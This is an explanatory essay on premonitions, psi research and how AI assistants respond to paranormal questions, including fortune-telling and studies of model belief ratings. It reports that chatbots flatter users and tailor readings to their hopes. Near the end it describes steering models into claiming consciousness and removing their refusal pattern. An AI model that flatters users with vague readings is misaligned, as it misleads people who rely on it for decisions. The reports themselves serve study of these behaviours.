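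The calculation also assumes that everyone remembers a dream every night and that one night's dream doesn't affect the next. Someone who remembers a dream only one night in five has 73 chances a year rather than 365, which cuts the 3.6% to 0.7%. Recurring dreams would concentrate the matches among fewer people, although the town would still have about 3,650 matches a year. Dreams also draw on the dreamer's worries. If your cousin drives too fast, he is more likely to crash, and you are more likely to dream that he does.

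What counts as a match probably matters most. The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller use birthdays to explain why in *Methods for Studying Coincidences* (1989). A group needs 23 people for an even chance that two share a birthday, but only 14 if birthdays one day apart also count, and seven if birthdays up to a week apart do. Dreamers also accept near matches. A dream about a cousin's crash might seem to come true if the cousin falls off a ladder, if a neighbour crashes, or if the accident happens three weeks later. Counting all these could easily raise the chance of a match from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000.

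Diaconis and Mosteller also discuss a woman who won the New Jersey lottery twice in four months, which newspapers reported as a 1 in 17 trillion event. That is roughly the chance that a particular person who buys one ticket in each of two lotteries will win both. But millions of Americans buy lottery tickets repeatedly, and two other statisticians calculated a better than even chance that someone in the country would win twice within seven years. Similarly, there is a large chance that somebody would have a particular dream on a given night, even though the chance for any one person is tiny.

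Suppose a 40-year-old has had one striking match between a dream and a later event in 20 years of adult dreaming. If the chance of a match is 1 in 10,000 per night, an ordinary dreamer would have a 52% chance of at least one in that time. Even if a precognitive dreamer were certain to have one, the likelihood ratio would be 1 ÷ 0.52, or about 1.9, which is very weak evidence of precognition, however extraordinary the dream felt.

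A natural experiment in the 1930s avoided the problem of memory because people reported their dreams before anyone knew the outcome. After the kidnapping of the aviator Charles Lindbergh's baby son in 1932, the Harvard psychologists Henry Murray and D. R. Wheeler appealed through a newspaper for dreams about the case and received about 1,300. The boy's body later turned up in a shallow grave in some woods. Only about 5% of the dreams had suggested that he was dead, and only four mentioned a grave, death and a place among trees. If only those four dreamers had come forward, and only after the body was found, their dreams would have seemed astonishing.

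### The case for precognition

Chance and memory can explain why premonitions would seem to happen even if precognition didn't exist, but they don't rule it out. Some researchers think laboratory experiments have shown that precognition exists, and their best-known evidence comes from Daryl Bem, a social psychologist at Cornell University.

In *Feeling the Future*, Bem (2011) reported nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. Most of them took a familiar psychological effect and reversed the order of events. For example, people usually remember words better if they have practised them, so Bem tested whether practising words *after* a memory test would improve people's scores on it. Eight of the nine experiments gave statistically significant results. The average effect size was 0.22, which psychologists consider small, meaning that scores differed from chance by about a fifth of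 the normal spread between scores.

In the first experiment, 100 students saw two curtains on a screen and clicked on the one they felt had a picture behind it, 36 times each. The computer chose the picture and its position only after they had clicked, so a student could beat chance only by detecting the future. Students were right 53.1% of the time when the picture was erotic, against the 50% expected, and 49.8% of the time when it wasn't. Students who described themselves as easily bored did best, at 57.6% on the erotic pictures.

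The 53.1% represents 828 correct guesses out of 1,560, which is 48 more than chance would give, or about one extra hit for every two students. By Bem's calculation, luck alone would produce a result at least this good about once in a hundred experiments. However, he varied the procedure during the experiment. Forty students each saw 12 erotic pictures, with negative and neutral pictures for comparison, while the other 60 each saw 18, with pleasant pictures for comparison. Such changes can create false positives if researchers make them after looking at the results. Readers can't tell from a published report whether that happened, which is one reason Bem's paper helped persuade psychologists to start registering their plans in advance.

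In 2018, Etzel Cardeña, a psychologist at Lund University in Sweden, made a broader case in *American Psychologist*, the leading journal of the American Psychological Association. He reviewed more than 750 studies of *psi*, researchers' term for telepathy, precognition and similar abilities, and concluded that psi was about as well supported as accepted findings in psychology and other fields.

Chris Roe, a parapsychologist at the University of Northampton, defends this comparison in his debate with French. The average effects in Cardeña's review were mostly between 0.1 and 0.2. When 270 psychologists repeated 100 published psychology experiments in 2015, the average effect was 0.2. But most of the original findings in that project failed to hold up, so having similar effect sizes does little to support psi. French replies that hundreds of psychological effects work almost every time, whereas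 a teacher has no real hope of demonstrating any psi effect to a class. Roe answers that in decades of teaching he has never found a psychological effect that reliable.

### Telepathy and mediums

The main test of telepathy is the *ganzfeld* experiment. A receiver relaxes with halved table-tennis balls over their eyes and steady noise in their ears, while a sender in another room concentrates on a picture or film clip. The receiver then tries to pick out that picture or clip from four options. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time, but over several decades parapsychologists have reported a success rate of about 30%.

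Individual ganzfeld studies often fail. Roe says we should expect this from small studies of a small effect, and he cites an analysis in which the mix of successes and failures roughly matched that expectation. Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025), in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, point out that most of these studies were exploratory. Nobody knows how many researchers stopped collecting data when the results looked good, or how many left a failed study unpublished. They propose a large project across many laboratories, with every decision registered beforehand. Until somebody runs it, the ganzfeld results justify further research but are a poor basis for telling a user that telepathy exists.

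Tests of mediums have to exclude cold reading and the Barnum statements that fit nearly everyone. Julie Beischel and Gary Schwartz tried to do this in a 2007 study at the University of Arizona. Eight mediums gave 16 telephone readings for clients who weren't present. The medium and the experimenter on the line knew only the dead person's first name. Each client later received two readings, without knowing which was theirs, and chose the one that fitted better. They chose correctly 13 times out of 16. Someone picking at random would do that well only about 1% of the time.

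This is a much better test than a séance because the medium gets no feedback and the client can compare two readings. But 16 choices is a very small sample, and the researchers deliberately paired dead parents with dead people of the clients' own age. A first name can reveal a person's generation, so a medium who hears "Dorothy" might describe an elderly woman, which could be enough for a client to tell the two readings apart.

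In 2005 Ciarán O'Keeffe and Richard Wiseman published a test with five professional mediums and five clients. Each medium gave a reading for every client while out of sight and hearing, and the clients rated statements from all the readings without knowing which were meant for them. They did not rate the statements meant for them more highly. Later studies by Beischel's group were again positive, and a 2021 meta-analysis of 18 experiments found results above chance overall. Research on mediums still lacks a large test, registered in advance and agreed to by both sceptics and supporters, like the one done for Bem's first experiment.

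### What happened when others repeated Bem's experiments

Other researchers soon failed to repeat Bem's results. *Failing the Future* (Ritchie, Wiseman and French, 2012) reports three preregistered repeats of the word-practice experiment, which found no effect in a combined 150 people. Bem and three colleagues later combined 90 experiments from various laboratories and reported a positive result overall. French points out that the 27 word-practice experiments in that collection, with 4,601 participants, showed no significant effect. The 14 experiments that resembled Bem's first one did show a significant effect, and their average effect was the largest of any type.

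For this reason, Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, chose the curtain experiment for their Transparent Psi Project. Before the study began, 29 experts discussed the design until they agreed on it. Fifteen, including Bem, favoured a psychic explanation of the original results, and 14 opposed it. The researchers fixed the analysis beforehand, and the computers sent every guess straight to a public website, so nobody could discard a disappointing session unnoticed.

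Ten laboratories in nine countries tested 2,115 people, who made 37,836 guesses about erotic pictures and were right 49.89% of the time. This result was 72 times more likely under pure chance than under the best-fitting of the project's planned alternatives. The researchers estimated a less than 1% probability that people's true success rate was above 50.6%. They also checked whether gifted people and people who reliably guess wrong were cancelling each other out. If so, people who did well on the odd-numbered trials should also have done well on the even-numbered ones, but the correlation was only 0.03.

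Roe objects that the researchers controlled for bias but paid too little attention to the participants' experience. About 60% of the trials took place in groups, and most of the laboratory leaders firmly disbelieved in psi, with a median score of 1.5 on a belief scale that runs from 0 to 36. Their attitude might have affected the people they tested. Kekecs and colleagues checked whether participants did better with experimenters who believed more strongly in psi, and found practically no relationship. A strong supporter, Patrizio Tressoldi of Padua, who scored 23, led one of the laboratories. But few of the experimenters were believers, so the check can't fully settle Roe's objection.

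After an outside audit, Kekecs and colleagues acknowledged several faults in the project in a correction to their paper (2023). The public record of changes to the software was incomplete, one auditor had ties to a participating laboratory, and experimenters had restarted at least five sessions against instructions. These faults would have cast serious doubt on a positive result, but they are much less worrying with a null result because it's hard to see how they could have hidden a real ability in thousands of people.

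Walleczek and colleagues then ran the experiment three more times online, and none of their studies showed precognition. In the first, people guessed the position of erotic pictures correctly 49.48% of the time, slightly less than chance. In the second, much larger study, they did so 49.65% of the time, a shortfall that luck would produce about once in 77 studies. The shortfall disappeared in the third and largest study, where 50.07% of 217,800 guesses were correct. This counts against the idea that people were using precognition to avoid the pictures. The researchers couldn't identify a cause for the earlier shortfall, but they consider a statistical fluke or an undetected error more plausible than psi.

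Across these three studies and the Transparent Psi Project, participants made about 420,000 guesses about erotic pictures and got 49.9% right. Researchers have had similar results with other designs. *A preregistered multi-lab replication of Maier et al. (2014, Exp. 4)* describes a test of whether 2,004 people would avoid unpleasant pictures that a computer had not yet selected. The data favoured no effect by about four to one.

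Some parapsychologists argue that psi is elusive by nature, so failed replications are to be expected. Rabeyron (2020), who worked with Bem on the analysis of 90 experiments, writes in *Why Most Research Findings About Psi Are False* that psi results lead to a paradox that raises doubts about whether the scientific method suits the subject. However, if an effect disappears under strict conditions, the results look exactly as they would if it had never existed. Walleczek and colleagues suggest looking for a measurable difference between the two cases, but so far nobody has found one.

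### Is precognition impossible?

Arthur Reber and James Alcock replied to Cardeña's review without discussing his data. In a summary of their case, *Why parapsychological claims cannot be true*, they argue that psi would break basic principles of science. Skeptical Inquirer's *From the Editor* lists these principles as causality, the direction of time, thermodynamics and the inverse square law (the rule that influences such as light weaken with the square of the distance). Reber and Alcock conclude that any data in favour of psi must come from faulty methods, just as data showing that pigs can fly would.

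In *The Data Are Irrelevant*, Cardeña (2019) answers that refusing to look at evidence is unscientific, and that physicists have been wrong before about what is impossible. He adds that eminent physicists have thought psi compatible with physics, and that in five older surveys only 3% to 14% of scientists called it impossible. Supporters often appeal to quantum entanglement, in which measurements on distant particles are linked. Walleczek and colleagues explain that quantum theory doesn't allow anyone to use these links to send a message, either across space or back from the future, so entanglement doesn't help explain premonitions, which would be messages from the future.

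Cardeña is right that an argument from physics can't replace examining the data, but Reber and Alcock's argument is a good reason to start by assigning precognition a very low probability. Precognition would overturn principles that have survived many tests, whereas a false positive in psychology requires only a small mistake or some luck. A surprising result should therefore persuade us only if other people can reproduce it, and Bem's did not replicate under conditions he helped to design.

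### How confident can an honest speaker be?

An honest speaker can say without qualification that striking matches between dreams and events happen by chance, because so many people dream on so many nights. They can also say that nobody has demonstrated precognition, telepathy or contact with the dead in a test that independent researchers can reliably repeat. In *Parapsychology*, Alcock (2020) makes the same point about the whole field. French thinks the best evidence justifies further research, but agrees that no psi effect has met this standard.

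When a user asks whether a particular dream foretold a particular accident, "almost certainly not" is a fair answer, and it would be even if Bem's results had held up. Participants in his first experiment picked the correct curtain on a screen 53.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so a single hit has a likelihood ratio of 0.531 ÷ 0.5, or about 1.06. An ability that weak would barely raise the chance that a correct dream was anything but luck. The claim that dreams work better than the curtain task would need its own evidence.

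The Transparent Psi Project would have missed an extremely weak effect, and Kekecs and colleagues say they haven't ruled out psi in general, so "Science has proved that precognition is impossible" goes too far. "Scientists are divided" is also misleading, because it suggests that the evidence is evenly balanced. The title *Entertaining without endorsing* (2018) describes a more defensible position, that people can take psi seriously as a research question without accepting that it exists.

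French also says he would change his mind if even one person who claims to leave their body could reliably identify hidden targets in distant places under proper controls. This would answer the sceptics who say such experiences are hallucinations.

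## Do assistants give Barnum-style readings?

Assistants probably do give Barnum-style readings when people ask for a tarot spread or a horoscope, but nobody seems to have measured how often. Researchers have mostly studied how people react to readings rather than what the readings contain. A user who says "ChatGPT described me exactly" may have received a paragraph that would suit most of her friends, one that repeats what she just typed, or one that really was specific to her.

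### The chatbot as an accidental psychic

In 2023 Baldur Bjarnason, who writes about the software industry, argued that chatbots had reproduced the psychic's con by accident. He wanted to explain why so many people believed that chatbots were intelligent, and he thought these believers sounded like people who had just seen a convincing psychic. He compared the psychic's con with chatbots in six stages.

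| Stage | With a psychic | With a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The audience selects itself | Sceptics rarely buy tickets | People who doubt AI are less likely to use it |
| Somebody sets the scene | The audience already "knows" that spirits can be faint and hard to hear | Users have heard that AI is powerful but still at an early stage, which excuses its mistakes |
| The audience narrows | The psychic makes a statement to a whole row and sees who reacts | Most users take an answer and leave, but some start a conversation |
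| The person is drawn in | A general statement seems to be about them | A plausible reply seems to be about them |
| The loop begins | The psychic makes more guesses, using the person's answers | The user asks more questions and finds more meaning in the replies |
| The person is convinced | They leave believing in the psychic | They leave believing that the chatbot thinks |

Bjarnason attributed the loop to preference training. He assumed that the people who rate replies seldom have the time or knowledge to check facts, so they reward whatever sounds right. The model would then learn to produce Barnum statements and safe guesses without anybody intending it. He compared AI developers to psychics who believe in their own gift.

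Much of this argument concerns how users interpret replies, and that part is sound. People do look for personal meaning in a conversation, as Garfinkel's subjects did with random answers, and a user who expects mistakes will forgive them. But users could do this whatever the model wrote, so their behaviour explains how a vague reply could impress somebody without showing whether the replies are vague.

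Bjarnason's claim about training does concern the replies, but he offered no measurements to support it. The claim also applies less well to subjects where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. Developers now train models on problems in these subjects by rewarding correct solutions, so a reply that only sounds right gets no reward. A computer can't check a tarot reading this way, so his suspicion is still reasonable for fortune-telling.

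Bjarnason's argument wrongly treats a probable reply as a generic one. A reply can be likely given one user's message without being true of most people. "Your flight leaves at 7.40, so set an alarm for five" is a likely reply to someone who has just typed in their itinerary, but it would be wrong for nearly everyone else. And a user's wish to be impressed doesn't affect whether a program written by a chatbot runs. Chatbots' success at such tasks is a good reason to reject the conclusion that their intelligence exists only in the user's mind.

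Models can also produce descriptions that distinguish one person from another. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had 33 people hold 20 short conversations with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash about ordinary matters, such as a recent mistake or where they would like to travel. A separate model read the transcripts and scored each person on five standard personality traits. Its scores correlated with those from a 50-item questionnaire at 0.38 to 0.58, depending on the trait, which couldn't have happened if it had described everyone the same way.

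The participants rated both sets of results at about 4 out of 5 for accuracy. Those ratings are much weaker evidence than the correlations, because Forer's students rated their identical sketches 4.26. Matšenas and colleagues didn't include any decoy profiles, so we can't tell whether people would have rated someone else's profile just as highly.

A chatbot also differs from a psychic in that its user usually types in the facts a psychic would have to draw out of a client. Someone who writes "I dreamed about a crash and now my cousin has been in one" has supplied the dream, the accident and the cousin. A reply that mentions all three may feel perceptive, even though the model has only repeated what the user wrote.

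### How people rate a made-up AI prediction

In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) tested how readily people believe a prediction about themselves when they think an AI produced it. They recruited 300 people online and kept the 238 who finished the survey and passed its attention checks. Participants gave the date, hour and place of their birth, took a short personality test, and played a game investing a pretend $10,000 over ten rounds. The researchers promised them three personalised predictions about their future investing, one based on astrology, one on their personality, and one on an AI's analysis of their play.

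In fact, the researchers had prepared all the predictions beforehand. Half the participants read that they were "more likely to make rational investment decisions" and would earn above-average returns. The other half read that they were impulsive and would do worse than average. Each person received three predictions that were nearly the same except for their opening sentences, which mentioned the Moon and Saturn, a Myers-Briggs profile, or the traces people leave online.

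Participants rated the predictions from 1 to 7. Those who received positive predictions gave them an average of 4.89 for validity (how convincing and accurate they were) and 5.18 for personalisation (how well they described the participant). Those who received negative ones gave an average of 3.70 for both, below the midpoint of 4. On these averages, only the group that received positive predictions found them convincing, although Lee and colleagues conclude that people generally did.

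In *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, a master's thesis on the same experiment, Lee (2024) adjusted the scores for differences between participants. Positive predictions scored 36% higher than negative ones for validity, 42% for personalisation, 27% for reliability and 22% for usefulness. But the predictions differed in content as well as tone. One described the participant as rational and the other as impulsive, so a careful investor would be right to rate the first higher. The experiment can't show whether positive predictions scored higher because they were flattering or because they were more often true.

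The supposed source also affected ratings. Participants rated the AI prediction 0.66 points higher for validity than the astrological one, although the two had almost the same content. They rated the AI and personality predictions about equally. Ballová Mikušková and Čavojová found no such advantage for psychological tests over astrology, so the effect of a scientific-sounding source may depend on the setting.

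People who believed more strongly in the paranormal gave the AI prediction modestly higher ratings. Each extra point on a 15-item belief scale was associated with a validity rating 0.02 points higher. Belief scores typically differed from the average by about 20 points, which corresponds to 0.4 points on the seven-point validity rating. Some of the items concerned God, the devil, and heaven and hell, so the scale measures conventional religion as well as belief in psychics.

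Participants who believed the astrological prediction also tended to believe the AI one. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that people approach AI superstitiously. A simpler explanation is that participants were judging nearly the same description three times. People who think of themselves as rational investors will agree with a description of them as rational investors, whether it is attributed to astrology or to AI.

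People who liked AI and people who were interested in their own investing also gave higher ratings, while older and more conscientious people gave lower ones. The researchers found no evidence that analytical thinkers were harder to convince. Analytical thinkers also didn't favour the AI prediction over the astrological one, though the researchers had expected them to.

These results describe how people responded in 2024. The researchers wrote the predictions themselves and used ChatGPT only to vary the wording, so no participant saw a chatbot's own attempt to describe them. The experiment shows that the label "AI" can make a made-up description believable, especially a pleasant one, but it didn't test what assistants write when somebody asks for a reading.

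### Asking chatbots for a fortune

Since then, researchers have studied people who ask real chatbots for readings, mostly in China. DeepSeek, a free Chinese assistant, became very popular there in early 2025. *Re-Tell the Fortune so I Can Believe It* (Ling, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 2 million WeChat posts mentioned DeepSeek divination that February. *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Divination by Prompt* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also combine social media posts with interviews.

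| Study | Online material | People interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | 1,842 posts and comment threads | 22 users |
| Lin and colleagues | 1,045 posts | 20 users |
| Li and colleagues | 232 posts and 23,340 comments | 26 users and 6 professional fortune-tellers |

People mostly ask about love and work. In the posts that Lin and colleagues collected, 27% concerned romance, 23% careers, 16% general fortune and 11% studies. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern, along with questions about lottery numbers, lost earphones, the afterlife of dead pets, and the best minute to try for a rare prize in a video game. Some users asked out of curiosity and others out of anxiety. A student preparing for a postgraduate entrance exam said she didn't really believe in the readings, but that they made her less anxious.

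Users often tell the model to act as a master of Bazi, a Chinese system that interprets a person's fate from the year, month, day and hour of their birth. They then supply those details, along with their sex and birthplace. Many share their prompts because they think a better prompt will produce a more accurate reading.

It is hard to say how many of these users believe the readings. Li and colleagues used a DeepSeek model to classify the comments they collected, and found that 43% expressed belief in the readings' accuracy and 18% expressed disbelief. Lin and colleagues classified posts by hand and found that 28% expressed trust, 36% scepticism and 6% outright distrust. The two teams used different categories. For example, Lin and colleagues counted people as sceptical if they wondered whether the model was just being nice. Neither sample represents chatbot users in general, because people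 with no interest in fortune-telling rarely comment on it.

Users usually judge a reading by whether it matches their lives. In one post, a user praises DeepSeek for finding a lost ring. The model had said the ring was near a source of water, and it turned up in the kitchen sink. "Near water" is a good guess for any lost ring, because people take their rings off to wash their hands and most homes have several places to do it.

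A lawyer told Li and colleagues that DeepSeek's tarot readings were "incredibly accurate". Her boyfriend drew cards to find out whether he had committed a traffic offence that day. Sometimes the model said he was fine, and sometimes it said the police might have seen him but not bothered to ticket him. Both answers would seem correct if no ticket arrived. Only the occasional prediction that he would definitely get a ticket was at real risk of being proved wrong, and the lawyer didn't say how many of those came true.

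Other reported successes are too specific to be Barnum statements. One commenter said that their DeepSeek reading correctly mentioned a change of schools in the fourth grade. But with so many readings, a few such hits will happen by chance, as with dreams that seem to come true, and the people who get them are the most likely to post.

Many users notice the weaknesses themselves. Seven of the 20 people interviewed by Lin and colleagues found readings vague and general. During a trial session, 17 noticed that the model adapted its answers to their tone and expectations, either by complimenting them or by raising a difficulty and then predicting that things would soon improve. Two welcomed this, while two others would have trusted a more neutral reading. A woman told Ling and colleagues that the readings were too "normal" because they always included advice to stay hopeful and assurances that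 she was worthy of love.

These complaints are probably the best available evidence that chatbots produce Barnum-style readings, but they come from a few people and mostly concern Chinese services. Li and colleagues note that Chinese rules require AI-generated content to be "positive, healthy, and uplifting", so DeepSeek's fortunes may be blander than those of assistants from other countries.

Some parts of a reading are easy to check. A Bazi reading starts with a chart that anyone with the right tables can calculate, and users often caught DeepSeek getting it wrong. They tended to blame the model rather than Bazi. The professional fortune-tellers, who have a commercial reason to criticize chatbots, also thought that chatbots made mistakes with charts, and said that chatbots lacked the spiritual power of a gifted human.

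Users also help make a reading fit through how they interpret it. One woman took a warning to pay attention to her kidneys as advice to go to bed earlier. Some people value interpreting readings themselves and don't want a model to do it for them. In *Interpretive Cultures* (2026), a study of AI-assisted tarot, several participants felt that a chatbot's instant answer got in the way of their own intuition, and some made themselves interpret the cards before asking the chatbot.

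### Asking again

A chatbot will often give a second reading immediately and for free, while a human fortune-teller will usually charge for one. Some users experiment by submitting the same birth details in separate conversations, or to DeepSeek, Gemini and ChatGPT, and comparing the results. Several commenters quoted by Li and colleagues lost faith when they asked the same question again and got a different answer.

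Comparing readings from different models is a sensible test, because contradictory readings can't all be right. But agreement is weaker evidence than some users suppose. Two models that learned from the same books on Bazi may give the same conventional interpretation of a chart, whether or not Bazi works. Vague readings also rarely contradict each other.

Other users repeat the question until they like the answer. A 52-year-old business owner told Ling and colleagues that he made the AI tell his fortune "again and again until I'm happy with it". Suppose each reading has a 30% chance of seeming right. If the readings vary independently, someone willing to ask five times has an 83% chance of getting at least one that seems right. The user may then forget the others, as a psychic's client forgets the failed guesses, although a chatbot leaves a written record.

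### Do the readings change what people do?

Lin and colleagues asked each of their 20 interviewees to choose something that mattered to them and get a reading about it. Before and after the reading, 17 of them rated their confidence in an outcome, such as having a paper accepted, from 0 to 100. Eleven became more confident, one became less so, and five didn't change, though two of those five had started at 100. Across all 17, the average change, regardless of direction, was 9.5 points, and the largest was 30.

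The remaining three people rated how likely they were to make a decision such as changing jobs, and their ratings changed by 5 or 10 points. None of the 20 had a comparison session without a reading. Some may have changed their ratings just because they had talked about the subject with a researcher.

The interviewees said readings rarely changed their decisions but sometimes affected the timing. One woman who was seriously considering leaving her job stayed after getting advice from the model not to quit in 2025. The advice matched worries she already had. Others postponed a competition or suspended an investment. Lin and colleagues describe these effects as modest, but staying in an unwanted job for several months could matter a great deal to the person. The researchers interviewed people only once, so they don't know how the delays turned out.

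### A test that would settle the question

Lin et al. and Li et al. both attribute much of the readings' apparent accuracy to the Barnum effect, but they infer this from what users say. Neither team tested whether a reading would have suited other people equally well, and Li et al. call for experiments to isolate the effect. No published study seems to have directly measured how vague models' replies to paranormal questions are.

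A matching test could show whether an assistant's readings are specific to the person. Researchers would ask the assistant for a reading for each of 100 volunteers, without showing it to them yet. Each volunteer would then see five readings in random order, their own and four written for other people, and pick the one that fitted best. If the readings contained nothing specific to the individual, about 20 of the 100 would pick their own by chance.

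Luck alone would produce 28 or more correct choices only about 3% of the time, so a result that high would suggest that the readings contained something specific. If people's true success rate were 35%, a test of this size would produce at least 28 correct choices more than 90% of the time. It would usually fall short of 28 if the true rate were 25%, so researchers would need more volunteers to detect a small effect.

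The researchers would also need to know how accurate the readings seem in normal use. They could give a second group of 100 people only their own readings and ask for a rating out of 5. The first group can't rate their own readings before choosing, because they would then recognise them. If the second group's ratings averaged 4.3 and only about 20 people in the first group picked correctly, the readings would seem personal while fitting other people just as well, as we should expect from Barnum content.

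The ratings are necessary because volunteers could pick at chance level whether the readings were vague or specific but wrong. A model that told random people they had twin daughters and a fear of horses would usually be wrong, and its readings would get low ratings. The choices are necessary because flattery can raise a rating without making a reading more specific. If all the volunteers chose the most flattering of the five readings, we would still expect about 20 of them to be right.

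The hardest part would be controlling for details that the volunteers supplied. Suppose a woman tells the assistant that she is a nurse, that she recently divorced, and that her father died in March. If her reading mentions hospitals and a lost father, she will immediately recognize it among four others. All 100 volunteers might identify their own readings this way, even if the assistant added only Barnum statements to what they typed.

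One solution is to give the assistant very little information, but even a date of birth reveals a person's age and star sign. A volunteer who knows she is a Scorpio could pick out the only reading that mentions Scorpio. The four decoys should therefore be readings for people of the same sex who were born at about the same time and asked about the same subject. The researchers should also start a new conversation for each reading and turn off any memory of earlier conversations.

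That version wouldn't cover the long, confiding messages many people write. For these, the researchers could give the assistant five volunteers' messages and have an editor remove anything in the readings that repeats or paraphrases a message. The editor shouldn't know which reading belongs to which volunteer. If volunteers still picked their own readings more often than chance, the assistant might have inferred something about them from how they wrote, much as the model in Matšenas and colleagues' experiment inferred personality from conversation. That would be real insight into the person, but not evidence of anything paranormal.

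Researchers could also measure the vagueness of each sentence in a reading by asking several hundred strangers whether it is true of them. The fewer who say yes, the more a sentence that is true of the user counts as evidence of insight, unless the user had already given the assistant that information.

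## What makes an assistant doubt or endorse a paranormal claim?

Language models mostly doubt spiritual explanations that nobody vouches for. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) told six models about an invented farming village called Harrow and asked them to rate how likely various explanations of local events were, from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). One explanation was that the spirits of a burial ground sent a fever every summer. When no villager vouched for them, spiritual explanations like this one received average ratings between 0 and 7, depending on the model.

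The models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3.5-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. They were less dismissive of religion. Religious statements such as "Some form of life continues after death" averaged between 27 and 45, compared with 77 to 89 for scientific statements such as "The moon causes tides". An assistant might therefore be more open to the idea that a robin was somebody's father than that a spirit cracked the village bell.

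Guan also told each model that it had lived in Harrow all its life and that everyone there knew the river and the burial ground had spirits. This raised the low ratings for spiritual claims to averages between 26 and 63. Guan points out that the models may simply have been playing a villager, but an assistant could play a similar role with a user who believes in spirits.

Two models gave spiritual claims higher ratings even when nobody in the village had endorsed those claims. When one villager said that a river spirit helped him make forecasts, DeepSeek-V3's average rating for spiritual claims rose from 7 to 30 and Llama's from 0 to 21. A user who describes a sign from a dead relative also assumes that spirits exist, so the wording of the message might make some models more likely to agree.

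### Whose word counts

People often defend a paranormal claim by citing the track record of the person who made it. Guan tested this with two villagers who forecast the state of the river every week. One was right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. Someone guessing by coin toss would get 18 or more right only about once in 5,000 attempts, so the better forecaster clearly knew something about the river.

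Guan then compared how likely the models rated an explanation when it came from the better forecaster and when it came from the worse one. Five of the six models rated natural explanations, such as a fever that starts in the goat pens, 18 to 30 points higher when the better forecaster gave them. For spiritual explanations, the difference was at most 6 points. Llama's ratings barely differed between the two men for either kind of explanation.

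The better forecaster's explanation of his method also affected his advantage. In one version he said he read a marked post in the water, and in another he said a river spirit showed him what to expect. His record was the same in both, but when he credited the spirit, his advantage on natural explanations fell by about 5 to 18 points in every model. His advantage on spiritual explanations rose by about one point in Qwen and fell in the other five models.

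The models were right to give the record so little weight on spiritual questions. Twenty river forecasts can show that a man knows about rivers, but not whether he made the forecasts by reading a post or hearing a spirit. A user might write, "My aunt predicted all three of my pregnancies, so she must be right that the house is haunted." Even if the aunt's predictions were impressive, they would be very weak evidence that the house is haunted.

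The near-zero starting point could also explain part of the result, because a model that rates a claim as almost certainly false is unlikely to change its rating much based on who makes the claim. The version with the lifelong villager helps check this. Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet and GPT-5 still gave the better forecaster only 5 to 9 extra points on spiritual claims, compared with 25 to 27 on natural ones. The gap disappeared in Qwen, so Qwen's low starting point probably explains its earlier result.

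### How models differ from people

In Guan's other two studies, the models separated religion from science more sharply than people do. One study used meaningless New Age statements, including an invitation to "explore the cosmos itself as an interface between faith and empathy". Earlier researchers had shown these statements to 10,195 people in 24 countries. A sample of 301 of those people found them more credible from a particle physicist (4.34 out of 7) than from a spiritual leader (3.69).

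Guan asked each model to answer both as itself and in the role of the 301 people, which gave 12 comparisons. The spiritual leader scored higher than the physicist in ten, and the two were practically tied in the others. When Guan rewrote the statements in equally meaningless physics vocabulary, the physicist scored higher in ten of the 12.

This doesn't show that the models accepted the spiritual leader's claims, because they may have been judging whether a statement suited its speaker. A physicist who talks about faith and empathy as an "interface" sounds odd. Guan also used only two statements of each kind, so other wordings might give different results.

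The second comparison concerned beliefs people held without knowing much about how or why they were true. People rated their confidence in a religious or scientific belief of their own, then imagined a trusted expert who shared it but called how it worked "a mystery". Their confidence fell by 0.61 points out of 7 for religious beliefs and 1.13 for scientific ones. When models played the same people, their confidence fell by between 1.01 and 1.58 points for scientific beliefs but hardly changed for religious ones.

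A model that adopts a believer's point of view may therefore not treat it as a problem when a user says that nobody knows how premonitions work. When the models answered as themselves, their initial confidence in the religious beliefs was so low (2.1 to 3.4 out of 7) that it could not fall much further.

All three studies collected numerical answers, and none involved a real conversation. A model that rates a burial-ground spirit at 4 out of 100 might still tell a grieving user that her father sent the robin, because rating a claim and comforting a user are different tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI have also since released stronger models than those Guan tested.

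### Models that claim to be conscious

Researchers can change a model's stated beliefs without arguing with it. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) did this in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* by making three small models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B) say that they were conscious.

While a model writes, its internal activity is a long list of numbers. Kim and colleagues averaged these numbers over replies that affirmed the model's consciousness, did the same for replies that denied it, and subtracted one average from the other. When they added the difference to a model's activity, a technique called steering, the model became much more likely to say it was conscious.

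They then asked whether 13 supernatural or disputed things existed, on a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely). The average rose from 1.20 to 2.11, or from roughly "probably does not exist" to "probably does exist". The table gives the averages for some of the individual items.

| Item | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Vampires | 0.84 | 2.12 |
| Astrology | 1.11 | 2.15 |
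| Telepathy | 1.23 | 2.09 |
| Ghosts | 1.23 | 2.06 |
| Communicating with the dead | 1.27 | 2.07 |
| Hypnotism | 1.82 | 2.11 |

Kim and colleagues also removed the internal pattern that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and the overall average rose to 1.63. They conclude that safety training suppresses spiritual beliefs along with claims of consciousness. They think this is a loss, because many people hold such beliefs and an assistant should be able to discuss them. But an assistant can explain such beliefs without sharing them.

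The figures in the table also suggest a simpler explanation, that steering made the models say yes more. Before steering, the models rated hypnotism, which is real, a full point higher than vampires. Afterwards, all 13 items scored between 2.05 and 2.16. The steered models also attributed almost as much of a mind to technology, such as cars and televisions (6.8 out of 10), as to humans (7.1). A model that had come to believe in spirits would surely still attribute much less of a mind to a television than to a person.

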